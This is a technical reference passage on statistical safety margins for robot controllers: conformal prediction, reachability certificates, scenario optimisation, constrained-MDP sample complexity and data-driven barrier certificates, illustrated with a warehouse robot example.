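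In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) criticise a control paper for choosing the level after seeing the data. They also object to papers that apply the method to pass/fail scores, 0 for a safe run and 1 for a failure, and read the result as a bound on the failure probability. With such scores the margin can only be 0 or 1. A margin of 0 is a prediction that the next run will be safe, while a margin of 1 allows either outcome and so is always correct. For a robot that fails too often, the guarantee holds only because the method returns 1 often enough, so a margin of 0 is not by itself an estimate of how often the robot fails.

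Coppola and Mazo recommend Clopper and Pearson's bound for counting failures. Their objection to conformal prediction is more about interpretation than arithmetic, because a tester who fixes ε and the rank in advance, and rejects the robot whenever the margin is 1, performs the exact counting test. Conformal prediction is more useful when the errors are measurements, because it can then be used to calculate how much room the robot needs.

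### One score for the whole run

The engineers record only the largest error from the hundreds of predictions in each run. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, explain that whole runs can be exchangeable even though the dependent time steps within them are not. The largest error also suits the safety claim, which fails if the 0.5 m limit is broken at any moment.

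The alternative is to calculate a separate margin for each time step. To keep the risk over a run of T steps within ε, engineers then give each step a risk of ε/T. This works because the risk over the whole run is at most the sum of the risks at each step (the union bound, which the Bonferroni correction also uses). For 20 steps and ε = 10%, each step gets 0.5%, so even the average guarantee needs at least 199 runs, compared with 9 for a whole-run score.

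The union bound also makes margins larger than necessary, because errors tend to occur together. If the network misjudges a person who suddenly turns, it may be wrong for ten steps in a row, and the sum counts that one mistake ten times. The 2022 planner by Lindemann and colleagues used per-step margins over 20 steps and aimed to cover 95% of runs, but in a test on 500 new pedestrian trajectories, the margins covered 498, or 99.6%.

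In the researchers' simulated car test, each drive had 60 planning steps, but they calculated margins for only 30 because their calibration runs were limited. With 1,500 runs and all 60 steps, the formula would have used the largest recorded error at every step.

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the two approaches on pedestrian predictions covering 2.5 seconds in 20 steps. Over 100 random divisions of the data, whole-run margins covered 95.6% of runs on average and per-step margins covered 99.5%, against a target of 95%. The whole-run margins were much smaller. In a second test, on a fighter jet's altitude, coverage was similar but the reduction in margin size was smaller. The researchers attribute the difference to more extreme errors in the pedestrian data, which affect the per-step margins more because each has to cover 99.75% of cases.

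Scoring a whole run by its largest error gives every step the same margin. Prediction errors usually grow with the time ahead, so the largest tends to come from the last step, and the resulting margin is too large for the first. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore multiply the error at each step t by a weight α_t before taking the maximum. If C is the ranked value of these weighted maxima, the margin at step t is C/α_t. They chose the weights using 50 runs and calibrated on the other 596. Using the same runs for both would fit the weights to those runs' errors, so the new run would no longer be exchangeable with them.

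The same method works for other errors, such as how far a machine strays from its planned path. Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, score each run by this distance, then shrink the region where the planner may place the path by the score at the chosen rank. The whole-run approach is also closely related to scenario optimisation, which chooses a plan that satisfies its constraints in a set of sampled cases.

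### When the guarantee covers only single steps

Some planners use per-step margins without dividing ε among the steps. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) simulates a robot that balances on a ball and must avoid moving obstacles. The robot plans 2.5 seconds ahead in 25 steps, and each step has a margin with 90% coverage. The margin grows from 1.7 cm for the present moment to 61 cm at the end of the plan.

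The robot collided in 7 of 30 random scenarios without the margins and in none with them. In a single 90-second run among three obstacles, the margins reduced collisions from three to one. Vu and Nguyen explain that their guarantee applies to one step and one obstacle at a time, and a long run involves many predictions, any of which can be wrong.

The calibration data also show why the number of independent runs matters. The 4,000 errors for each step came from 200 trajectories, sampled at 20 moments each. In a separate test, the margins covered between 89.3% and 91.0% of cases at each step, close to the intended 90%. A guarantee for the whole 2.5-second plan would be harder to get, because the union bound would allow each step a risk of only 0.4%. That requires at least 249 independent trajectories, more than the 200 available, and a guarantee for the full 90 seconds would require many more.

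### Particular situations and severe errors

The ε of a conformal margin, like a certified failure rate, is an average over situations, so it can hide frequent failures in one of them, such as a blind corner. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, where neither group would be happy with a stated error rate of 5%.

Vovk proved that, without further assumptions, no method can provide the 1 − ε guarantee separately for every situation in any useful form. If situations vary continuously and never repeat exactly, a method with such a guarantee would have to return an infinite margin at least 1 − ε of the time. This is because the calibration runs contain no other example of the exact situation at hand, and there could always be a distribution in which that situation is far worse than similar ones.

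Engineers can get guarantees for a few broad groups, for example by dividing the warehouse into areas and ranking the errors in each area separately. With the exact version, ε = 10% and 95% confidence, this takes at least 29 runs per area. If they want the guarantees for ten areas to all hold at once, they can divide δ equally among the areas, and each area then needs at least 51 runs. They can also make the margin larger in situations where predictions are poor, such as when a person is far away and harder to locate, but the guarantee remains an average over situations.

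The ranked error also doesn't show how far the larger errors exceed it. With 100 runs and the 91st error as the margin, nine errors are larger. If the largest were 4 m instead of 0.4 m, the margin would be the same. Two warehouses could both have a margin of 0.19 m, even if the runs that exceed it do so by 8 cm on average in one and by a metre in the other.

Limiting the severity of failures requires a different measure, such as the average error in the worst 10% of runs. Lindemann and colleagues mention such risk metrics as an alternative in their 2024 survey. As with average reward, a finite-sample upper bound on this average requires a known limit on how large an error can be, and setting that limit too high makes the bound loose.

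## What does a larger margin buy, and what does it cost?

A larger margin covers more of a controller's errors, but it also rules out situations that the controller would have handled safely. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, measured this tradeoff on simulated cars and rockets. Their margin is a cut-off on a learned safety score, and they recorded how large a safe region each cut-off left.

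### States from which a crash is unavoidable

Their main example has three cars on an open plane. Each car drives at a constant speed and can only steer, and two cars collide if they come within 0.25 units of each other. Two position coordinates and a heading describe each car, so nine numbers describe the system. From some states no steering can prevent a collision, for example when two cars are almost touching and heading straight at each other. Control engineers call the set of such states the backward reachable tube.

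The value function V measures how far a state is from this tube. At each moment, the safety score is the smallest distance between any two cars minus 0.25. V(x) is the lowest score during a run that starts in state x, if the cars steer as well as possible:

V(x) = max over all steering choices of (min over time of the safety score).

If V(x) is zero or less, x is in the tube. V also defines a controller that always steers in the direction that raises V fastest.

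Engineers traditionally compute V on a grid. With 101 points per dimension, a grid in three dimensions needs about a million points, and one in nine dimensions needs about 10^18. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation that V obeys. The learned values contain errors, so some states with a positive learned value lead to a crash under the learned controller.

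The margin is a level c. Engineers declare a state safe only if its learned value is above c, so c = 0.1 demands that the predicted closest approach leave 0.1 units to spare. (Lin and Bansal write δ for this level and β for the chance of a wrong certificate, which is δ here.)

### Raising the level until no sample fails

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, first set the level with a simple loop:

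1. Sample n states from those currently declared safe, and simulate a run from each.
2. If any run crashes, raise c to the highest learned value among the crashing states.
3. Repeat with new samples until no run crashes.

The loop usually ended after three or four rounds. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 10^−16, each round used 75,683 samples, about twice what the exact zero-failure rule requires. Repeating the test adds little risk here because each round uses new samples. A bad level passes a given round with probability at most δ, so the chance of a wrong certificate over four rounds is at most 4δ.

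The final level depends on the quality of the network. In a simpler problem, where one car avoids a disc of radius 0.25, a network that Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained needed a level of 0.37. A fully trained one needed −0.0016, which means it was already slightly too conservative. For the three cars, the loop removed 26% of the states that the network had classified as safe.

The margin removes a lot of safe volume because the worst sampled failure sets the level for every state. The undertrained network's failures clustered around one heading, but the safe set shrank at every heading. When Lin and Bansal sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and set a level for each group, they recovered 35% more safe volume. The three-car certificate was also much stricter than intended. About five of a million new states from the certified set led to a crash, while ε = 0.1% would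 have allowed a thousand.

Further testing can't return this region to the certified set. A larger sample is more likely to include a rare crash at a high learned value, so the certified set tends to shrink as n grows.

### Accepting some failures

The 2023 method keeps the level fixed and counts how many sampled states crash. If k of n crash, the certificate gives the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the fraction of declared-safe states that are actually unsafe. At a lower level, more states are declared safe and usually more of the samples crash, so engineers can plot certified safety against safe volume to see how much certified safety changes with each step.

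Lin and Bansal certified 56% of the three-car state space as 99.999% safe when they allowed no crashes. When they allowed some crashes, they certified 81% of it as 99.974% safe. The certified region grew by 45%, and the upper bound on its unsafe share rose from 0.001% to 0.026%.

The new limit is an average over the larger set. Nearly all the unsafe states could be in the added territory, in which case up to about 0.08% of it, or one state in 1,200, would be unsafe. The percentages also refer to volume, so cars that often drive near the edge of the certified set would meet unsafe states more often than uniform sampling suggests. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can have the promised probability without being close in shape to the true reachable set.

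Both certificates use δ = 10^−16, a chance of one in ten million billion that the sample was misleading. The number of clean runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so going from δ = 5% to 10^−16 takes about twelve times as many runs. That is feasible in simulation but rarely on a warehouse floor. Lowering δ has even less effect when the sample is large and contains failures. In one of Lin and Bansal's examples, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states crashed, and the upper bound on the unsafe share is 0.021% at 90% confidence and 0.027% at δ = 10^−16. But δ covers only bad luck in sampling, and an error in the simulator is far more likely.

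### The same margin from two theories

Lin and Bansal derived their certificate twice, from conformal prediction and from scenario optimisation, and proved that the first reduces to the second. A scenario program selects the best decision that satisfies a constraint in every sampled case except the k that the engineer discards. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) describes discarding as a way to trade feasibility for performance.

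For the warehouse robot, the decision is the margin g, and each calibration run contributes its largest prediction error e_i:

minimise g, subject to e_i ≤ g for every run that remains.

After the engineers discard the k largest of the n errors, the smallest permitted g is the largest remaining error, which has rank n − k from the smallest. Conformal prediction selects the same error if the rank it uses is also n − k. With 100 runs and ε = 10%, the engineers discard the nine largest errors, and both methods return the 91st smallest.

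The guarantees also match, because both theories use the same binomial sum for the probability that more than a fraction ε of new runs exceed the margin.

The match is this simple because the engineers choose only one number. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves links in both directions and gives the general discarding bound for d decision variables. This bound extends the sum by d − 1 terms and multiplies it by C(k + d − 1, k). The factor is 1 when d = 1, but 732 when d = 2 and k = 731.

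### Choosing the level after seeing the curve

O'Sullivan and colleagues also found a flaw in Lin and Bansal's 2023 derivation. The discarding theorem requires the engineer to fix k before sampling, but Lin and Bansal count k afterwards. Coppola and Mazo also criticised them for choosing the same paper's conformal error level after seeing the data.

This objection does not invalidate the reported numbers if the engineers fixed the set of states in advance. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that an ordinary test on held-out samples gives the same binomial bound even when k is observed. They also repair the conformal proof by dividing δ among all n + 1 possible counts. In their simulated example with δ = 10^−9, the repair raised the average bound from 2.26% to 2.80% with 1,500 samples, and from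 0.73% to 0.84% with 15,000.

Lin and Bansal's theorem covers one fixed set, so the stated δ does not apply when an engineer chooses the level from the finished curve. An engineer who compares many levels will tend to pick one where the sample happened to contain few crashes.

If the engineer fixes 1,000 candidate levels in advance and calculates each bound with δ = 10^−16, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 10^−13. The three-car trade-off therefore still holds, with slightly less confidence than stated. At δ = 5%, the same 1,000 bounds would give no joint guarantee. To keep the joint chance of error to 5%, each bound would need δ = 0.005%, which takes about 3.3 times as many clean runs. Alternatively, the engineer can test the chosen level on a new sample.

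Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, offer a guarantee for every level at once, with no list of candidates, by drawing a confidence band around the whole distribution of scores. Their simplest band has the same width everywhere, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.23 percentage points for 3,684,118 samples and δ = 10^−16. That is almost nine times the unsafe share that Lin and Bansal certified, so the list of candidates is better for rare failures.

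### Improving the learned values

A network with fewer errors needs less margin. Lin and Bansal's "outlier-adjusted" method simulates runs from many states and retrains the network on the safety scores from those runs. The retraining penalizes overestimates of safety a thousand times as heavily as underestimates. The table gives the share of the state space certified as 99.99% safe, again at δ = 10^−16.

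| Task | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0% | 19% |

In the rocket tasks, a state counts as safe if the rocket can reach its landing zone from there. When there were no-go zones beside the landing zone, no level of the original network met the 99.99% requirement, so a larger margin could not have helped.

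If both experiments used the same network, the three-car figure of 78.2% also suggests that most of the earlier gain came from relaxing certified safety from 99.999% to 99.99%, which recovered 22 points of territory. Relaxing it further to 99.974% would then have recovered only about three.

In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) improved the network during its original training. A planner tries many control sequences in simulation, and the network learns from both the equation and the best result found for each state. Certified safety in this table is 99.9%.

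| System | State variables | DeepReach | With planner's results | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 2.0 to 5.0 hours |
| Quadrotor drone | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 1.6 to 3.0 hours |
| Large benchmark | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 1.3 to 2.8 hours |

A few extra hours of training therefore recovered more states than any choice of level could. In a simpler drone problem where Feng and colleagues could compute the exact answer, 26.2% of states were safe and their method certified 24.6%.

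Engineers can also build the margin into training. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) penalise a network more heavily for violating the equation in the unsafe direction, and aim for a small margin on the safe side. They prove that an exact solution of their modified equation never exceeds the true value, and falls below it by at most the margin times the time remaining. A trained network only approximates that solution and still violated the required inequalities at 1–3% of sampled states, so it needs testing as well. After a correction based on 200,000 samples, the region declared unsafe for the three cars covered 24.7% of the state space, compared with 37.9% for DeepReach.

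### The cost in performance

A level can also determine when a safety controller takes over from the ordinary one. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara and Yang, 2025) uses conformal prediction to calibrate this switch. A higher level makes the safety controller intervene earlier and more often, which interrupts the task.

Givens and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulated chase between two aircraft. Their new network avoided every collision with the level set to zero. DeepReach and a variant trained with a planner did so only at levels of 0.03 or more, where they intervened 60–80% more often than the new network.

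An extreme margin can make the system less safe. When Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that discourages excess caution, the network classified every state as unsafe. The aircraft then collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice the 17.8% without a safety controller. The safety controller was always steering, presumably using a value function that no longer separated better states from worse ones.

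### When the margin blocks every aisle

Suppose every aisle in the warehouse is 2.2 m wide. A person standing against one shelf takes up 0.5 m, the robot is 0.7 m wide, and it needs 0.1 m of space beside the other shelf. This leaves 0.9 m between the robot and the person. The rule requires 0.5 m of that, so the robot can pass only if its margin for prediction errors is at most 0.40 m.

With the exponential errors assumed earlier and 1,000 calibration runs, keeping the risk that an error exceeds the margin to 10%, at 95% confidence, takes a margin of about 0.20 m, and the robot can get through. For a 1% risk, the same 1,000 runs give an average margin of 0.43 m, and a single person in any aisle blocks the robot. With 14,979 runs, the margin falls to 0.38 m and the robot can get past a person again, because the larger sample removes 5 cm that only covered uncertainty about the errors.

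If people are standing in all the aisles, the robot with the 0.43 m margin waits, so it breaks no safety rule but makes no deliveries. The situation is harder when someone walks up to the waiting robot. Once that person is 0.8 m away, they are inside the robot's planned clearance of 0.93 m, and every action, including standing still, violates the planner's constraint. The planner then returns no route, and the robot needs a fallback rule such as braking or backing away. The conformal guarantee does not cover runs without a permitted route, so the engineers have to test the fallback separately.

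## How much more data does zero violation need than small violation?

Engineers can also apply a margin during training by holding the controller to a stricter limit than the real one. The amount of training data needed depends on whether the finished controller may exceed the real limit slightly or not at all.

Researchers study this question with a model called the constrained Markov decision process. A run lasts H steps. At each step the controller is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions, and these determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step brings a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1. The goal is to

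maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b.

Suppose a warehouse run has ten steps. The robot earns up to 1 per step for progress on its delivery, and each step within 1 m of a person adds 1 to a safety total. The operator caps the average total at b = 2.5, so the robot may spend an average of up to 2.5 steps per run that close to people. This rule is softer than the 0.5 m limit.

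The learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, so it can only come close to the best policy. With a tolerance η, it can have one of two goals:

- Relaxed feasibility: the expected reward is within η of the best possible, and the expected cost is at most b + η.
- Strict feasibility: the expected reward is within η of the best possible, and the expected cost is at most b.

(The papers write ε for this tolerance, but elsewhere in this reference ε is a failure probability.) With η = 0.5, the relaxed goal allows the robot an average of 3.0 steps near people, and the strict goal allows 2.5. Either goal must be met with confidence 1 − δ over the training data.

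The feasibility slack ζ, also called the Slater constant, is b minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. If the most cautious policy spends 0.5 steps near people on a quiet shift, ζ is 2. If it can't get below 2.0 steps on a busy shift, ζ is 0.5.

### The two rates

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches the relaxed goal after about SAH³/η² training runs and the strict goal after about SAH⁵/(η²ζ²). Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. The strict goal therefore takes H²/ζ² times as many runs, which is 25 times on the quiet shift and 400 times on the busy one.

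The relaxed rate matches the known minimum for learning with no safety constraint. If small violations are acceptable, adding the constraint requires almost no extra data.

"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost doesn't exceed b, and b must be above zero. Costs are never negative, so ζ can't be larger than b. A rule that the robot must never come near anyone has b = 0 and no slack, so the strict bound gives no finite number of runs.

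### Where the extra factor comes from

The strict rate follows from a short argument about the tightened limit, b − Δ.

1. After K training runs, the learner's estimate of a policy's cost is off by about √(SAH³/K). If it trained against b itself, the true cost could exceed b by that much, so Δ has to be at least as large as the error.
2. Tightening the limit costs reward. Suppose the robot follows the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of runs, chosen at random, and the best policy for the limit b in the rest. Its expected cost is at most (1 − Δ/ζ)b + (Δ/ζ)(b − ζ) = b − Δ, so it meets the tightened limit. It loses at most H in each run with the safest policy, or HΔ/ζ on average.
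3. To keep this loss within η, Δ can be at most ηζ/H.
4. The estimation error has to fit inside Δ, so √(SAH³/K) ≤ ηζ/H. Solving for K gives K ≥ SAH⁵/(η²ζ²).

Liu and colleagues use half this Δ, which leaves the other half of η for learning errors and changes only the constant.

For η = 0.5, Δ is 0.1 on the quiet shift and 0.025 on the busy one, so the robot trains with limits of 2.4 and 2.475. The busy shift has the smaller margin because tightening the limit there reduces reward more, and a smaller margin requires more accurate estimates.

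The extra data therefore improves reward more than it improves safety. On the quiet shift, an engineer could set Δ = 1 and avoid violations with about SAH³ runs, a quarter of what the relaxed goal needs. But the tighter limit alone could reduce the robot's reward by five of its ten possible points. A high cut-off on a learned safety score has a similar drawback.

The loss of HΔ/ζ is a worst case. Tightening the limit reduces the reward little or not at all if the safest policy's reward is nearly as high as the best policy's, or if the best policy's cost is already below b − Δ.

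### What the algorithm returns

The algorithm gives cost a weight and finds the policy with the highest reward minus weight times cost, according to its current estimates. If that policy's estimated cost is above the training limit, the algorithm raises the weight, and otherwise it lowers it. After many such rounds, the robot does one run with a policy chosen at random from those found, and the algorithm uses the new data to improve its estimates.

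To encourage exploration, the algorithm overestimates the reward of actions it has rarely tried and underestimates their cost. When the goal is zero violation, the tightened limit also makes up for this underestimate. When small violation is allowed, Liu and colleagues instead loosen the limit by η/2.

The finished controller is a mixture of all the policies used in training, and it picks one at random for each run. Its expected cost, averaged over these picks, is at most b, but individual policies may exceed b, so an operator who keeps only one of them loses the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover training, when the robot may exceed b.

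### Why a better algorithm can't remove the factor

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that the strict goal is inherently harder. In their model a run never ends, but each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, which gives an effective length of L = 1/(1 − γ). Even with a simulator that can start from any state with any action, every algorithm that reaches the strict goal needs at least about SAL⁵/(η²ζ²) samples on some problems.

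They explain the reason with a choice between two actions. In the warehouse, suppose a direct route earns 10 and costs b + ζ, while a detour earns nothing and costs b − ζ. The best policy takes each route half the time, which on average earns 5 and costs exactly b.

Now suppose the learner overestimates the cost of the detour by 0.1 and makes no other error. To keep its estimated cost within b, it has to take the detour more often. On the busy shift, with ζ = 0.5, it takes the detour 55.6% of the time and loses 0.56 in reward. On the quiet shift, with ζ = 2, it takes the detour 51.3% of the time and loses 0.13. For a small error e, the loss is about He/(4ζ), where H is the reward of the direct route.

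Under the relaxed goal, the learner could keep taking each route half the time. For any ζ, the error raises its estimate of the average cost by 0.05, well within the tolerance of 0.5.

The full proof uses SA + 1 problems, each differing from the base case in at most one transition probability. Each difference changes the reward of an action by much less than η, so a learner that maximized only reward could ignore it. But it also changes the cost by about ηζ/L, which is enough to shift the best permitted reward by more than η. Detecting the difference takes about L³/(ηζ/L)² samples for each of the SA state-action pairs, and multiplying by SA gives the bound.

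Liu and colleagues extend this bound to learning from ordinary runs, with H in place of L. A simulator can generate ordinary runs, so an algorithm that needed less data than the bound when learning from them would also need less with the simulator, which is impossible.

### Long-run averages and several limits

The same gap appears when the operator cares about the average per step over an indefinitely long run. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* that the strict goal takes 1/ζ² times as much data as the relaxed one. This agrees with the earlier ratio because ζ is now measured per step. A slack of 2 over ten steps is 0.2 per step, and 1/0.2² is again 25.

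The upper bounds assume a limit on how much results vary, and part of the lower bound applies only to learners that sample every state and action equally often. The solution is again a mixture of policies, but the robot picks one at the start and follows it forever. If that policy exceeds the limit b, the robot exceeds it permanently, even though the average over possible picks is within the limit.

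A warehouse may also have separate limits on closeness, speed and noise. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) extended the discounted results to d limits in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. Their sample-size bound grows in proportion to d for the relaxed goal and d³ for the strict one, so three limits multiply it by 3 and 27, respectively.

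| Setting | Relaxed goal | Strict goal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of H steps (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/η² | SAH⁵/(η²ζ²) | H²/ζ² |
| Discounted, effective length L (Vaswani and colleagues) | SAL³/η² | SAL⁵/(η²ζ²) | L²/ζ² |
| Average per step (Wei and colleagues) | SAM/η² | SAM/(η²ζ²) | 1/ζ² |
| Discounted, d limits (Buckley and colleagues) | dSAL³/η² | d³SAL⁵/(η²ζ²) | d²L²/ζ² |

In the third row, M measures how long the effects of the starting state last.

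The d³ factor may come from the proof rather than the problem. Buckley and colleagues point out that an earlier strict bound grows only with d, although it depends more heavily on L. For the relaxed goal, *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) gives a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits, but the number of samples needed for each state and action increases with S.

Adding limits can also reduce the slack ζ. With several limits, ζ is the room that the best compromise policy leaves under its tightest limit, so a new speed limit can lower ζ but never raise it. If the new limit halves ζ, the strict goal takes four times as much data, on top of any factor for d.

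### What does not carry over to a real robot

These are worst-case rates for small tables of states. With 1,000 states, five actions, ten steps and η = 0.5, the relaxed formula gives 20 million runs, or about 274 years for a robot that makes 200 runs a day. The strict formula gives 500 million runs on the quiet shift and 8 billion on the busy one, even without the constants. A laser scanner alone has far more than 1,000 possible readings.

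*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the same two goals for models that are linear in a set of features, but Liu and colleagues leave function approximation, including neural networks, to future research. But the mixing argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so a neural controller that can switch at random to a safer policy also loses at most HΔ/ζ when an engineer tightens its limit by Δ.

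Checking a finished controller takes much less data than proving that training will produce a good one. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 test runs are enough to estimate its average cost to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, regardless of S, A and ζ. The test doesn't show whether another policy would have earned more reward.

A limit on expected cost is also different from a limit on the chance of a bad run. A robot that spends all ten steps near people in a quarter of its runs, and none in the rest, meets the limit of 2.5. Engineers can instead give a run a cost of 1 if it breaks the 0.5 m rule and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the failure probability, and b is ε. For ε = 1%, ζ is at most 0.01, so the ratio H²/ζ² is at least a million for ten-step runs. With η = 0.5, the relaxed goal would allow failures in 51% of runs. A useful tolerance would have to be well below 1%, so the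 relaxed goal would need a lot of data too.

Engineers also rarely know ζ before training, and the strict algorithm needs it to set both Δ and the largest weight it can put on cost. Buckley and colleagues note that any positive lower bound on ζ works, but guessing half the true value quadruples the data required. Guessing too high is more dangerous, because the largest weight may then be too small to keep the policy within its limit.

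Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ, the safest policy's slack, to within 20%. The learner ignores reward, searches only for the safest policy, and collects samples until the estimated slack is at least nine times its possible error. For L = 10 and η = 0.5, this takes about 1/400 of the data needed for zero violation, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the safest policy only just meets the limit, ζ is zero and the search will almost certainly never stop.

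## Can tests at sampled states support a guarantee for every state?

Each guarantee so far allows a share of failed runs, a share of unsafe states or a small excess cost. A barrier certificate, by contrast, covers every state in a region. Engineers who learn one from data can check it at only finitely many states, but a margin can extend the result to the states in between.

### What a barrier certificate proves

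A barrier certificate is a function h of the system's state. It is positive inside a region that contains only safe states, and zero at the region's edge. Its rate of change must also keep the system inside:

rate of change of h ≥ −h.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards a person standing still s metres away, and let h = s − 0.5. If the robot can change speed instantly, the condition lets it approach at up to 1 m/s from 1.5 m away and up to 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m. At 0.5 m it has to stop. The permitted speed shrinks to zero along with h, so h never becomes negative.

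A real robot needs room to brake. If it can slow down by 1 m/s every second, stopping from speed v takes v²/2 metres, and h = s − 0.5 − v²/2 works as a safety certificate. Such formulas are hard to find for complicated machines, so researchers train a neural network or fit a polynomial instead. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that failing to find a certificate does not prove a system is unsafe.

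### Closing the gaps between samples

Let q(x) be the rate of change of h at state x, plus h(x). The certificate needs q(x) ≥ 0 everywhere, but training enforces this only at samples. Suppose q changes by at most L per unit of distance between states (L is its Lipschitz constant), and every state lies within a distance τ of a sample. If q is at least Lτ at every sample, then for any state x with nearest sample x_i,

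q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − L × distance(x, x_i) ≥ Lτ − Lτ = 0.

The argument involves no probability, so it leaves no share of states uncovered.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) built such margins into training in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. They started with a known model and recordings of an expert safely controlling the system. In their two-dimensional example, h must be at least 0.1 at the safe samples and at most −0.3 at samples in a surrounding layer that they treat as unsafe. At the expert's states, q must be at least 0.01. Every state in the recorded region is within 0.017 of a sample, so where q only just meets its margin, its slope can be at most 0.6.

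Increasing these margins would make h steeper, which in turn would require larger margins. The nearest safe and unsafe samples are 0.17 apart, and h has to fall by 0.4 between them, so it needs a slope of at least 2.4. Robey and colleagues therefore leave a buffer zone where h can fall gradually. They certified a ring with about half the area that the data covered.

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, work without a model. They start the system in randomly chosen states, record where it goes next, and use a scenario program to find a polynomial B that satisfies the conditions at all the samples. In their convention, low values of B are safe. B must be at most 1 in the initial states and at least λ in the unsafe ones, and it must rise by at most c per step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe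 state within H steps is then at most (1 + cH)/λ, which is 1% when c = 0.01, H = 100 and λ = 200.

### From ten samples to a billion

If L = 2 and the margin is 0.1, then τ = 0.05. If the states fill a unit cube and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.1.

| State variables | Samples with margin 0.1 | Samples with margin 0.2 |
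|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 15,625 |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,953,125 |

Three cars on a plane have nine state variables. A billion one-second tests take 32 years, which is why Samari and colleagues consider these methods mainly suitable for simulators. With ordinary straight-line distance, a regular grid in nine dimensions would need about 20 trillion samples. Doubling the margin would cut the number of samples by a factor of 512, but only if some certificate can meet the larger margin.

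Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) starts from a scenario guarantee that at most a share ε of states violates the condition, and adds a margin of L × ε^(1/D), where D is the number of state variables. This margin is enough because, in a unit cube, violating states that fill at most a share ε can't contain a whole neighbourhood of radius ε^(1/D), so each of them has a state that satisfies the condition within that distance. For ε = 1%, the distance is 0.01 in one dimension but 0.6 in nine, which gives a margin of 1.2 when L = 2. Reducing that margin to 0.1 requires an ε of about 2 × 10⁻¹², which takes more than a trillion samples.

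Concentrating the samples where the machine goes can help. Robey and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations cover a much smaller region than the full state space. Knowing the system's structure can help even more. If engineers know that a system is linear and can measure its state without noise, a single recording can determine its behaviour completely. For nine state variables and three control inputs, Samari and colleagues' condition requires a recording of at least 12 time steps with sufficiently varied inputs.

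### Where L comes from

Engineers who have a model can calculate an upper limit on L, but it may be far too high. Robey and colleagues note that computing the exact value for a neural network is NP-hard. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives a simple upper limit for h, but they describe it as quite loose. If the limit is ten times too high, the samples have to be ten times closer together, which in nine dimensions requires a billion times as many.

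L can also depend on the certificate that engineers are still searching for. For a quadratic certificate, the formula for L in *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* includes the size of the certificate's coefficients. Engineers therefore have to cap those coefficients before the search or check L afterwards.

Without a model, they have to estimate L from data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes one method:

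1. Draw pairs of data points and record the steepest slope between the two points of any pair.
2. Repeat this many times to get a collection of steepest slopes.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the collection, and use its estimated upper end as L.

The result is an estimate, and L may be higher. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that L is the steepest slope anywhere, so an incomplete sample can support a lower bound on it but not an upper one. The samples can miss a steep stretch between them. The planar example by Robey and colleagues has this weakness too, because they calculated the slopes at the samples, while their theorem needs the steepest slope in the neighbourhood of each sample.

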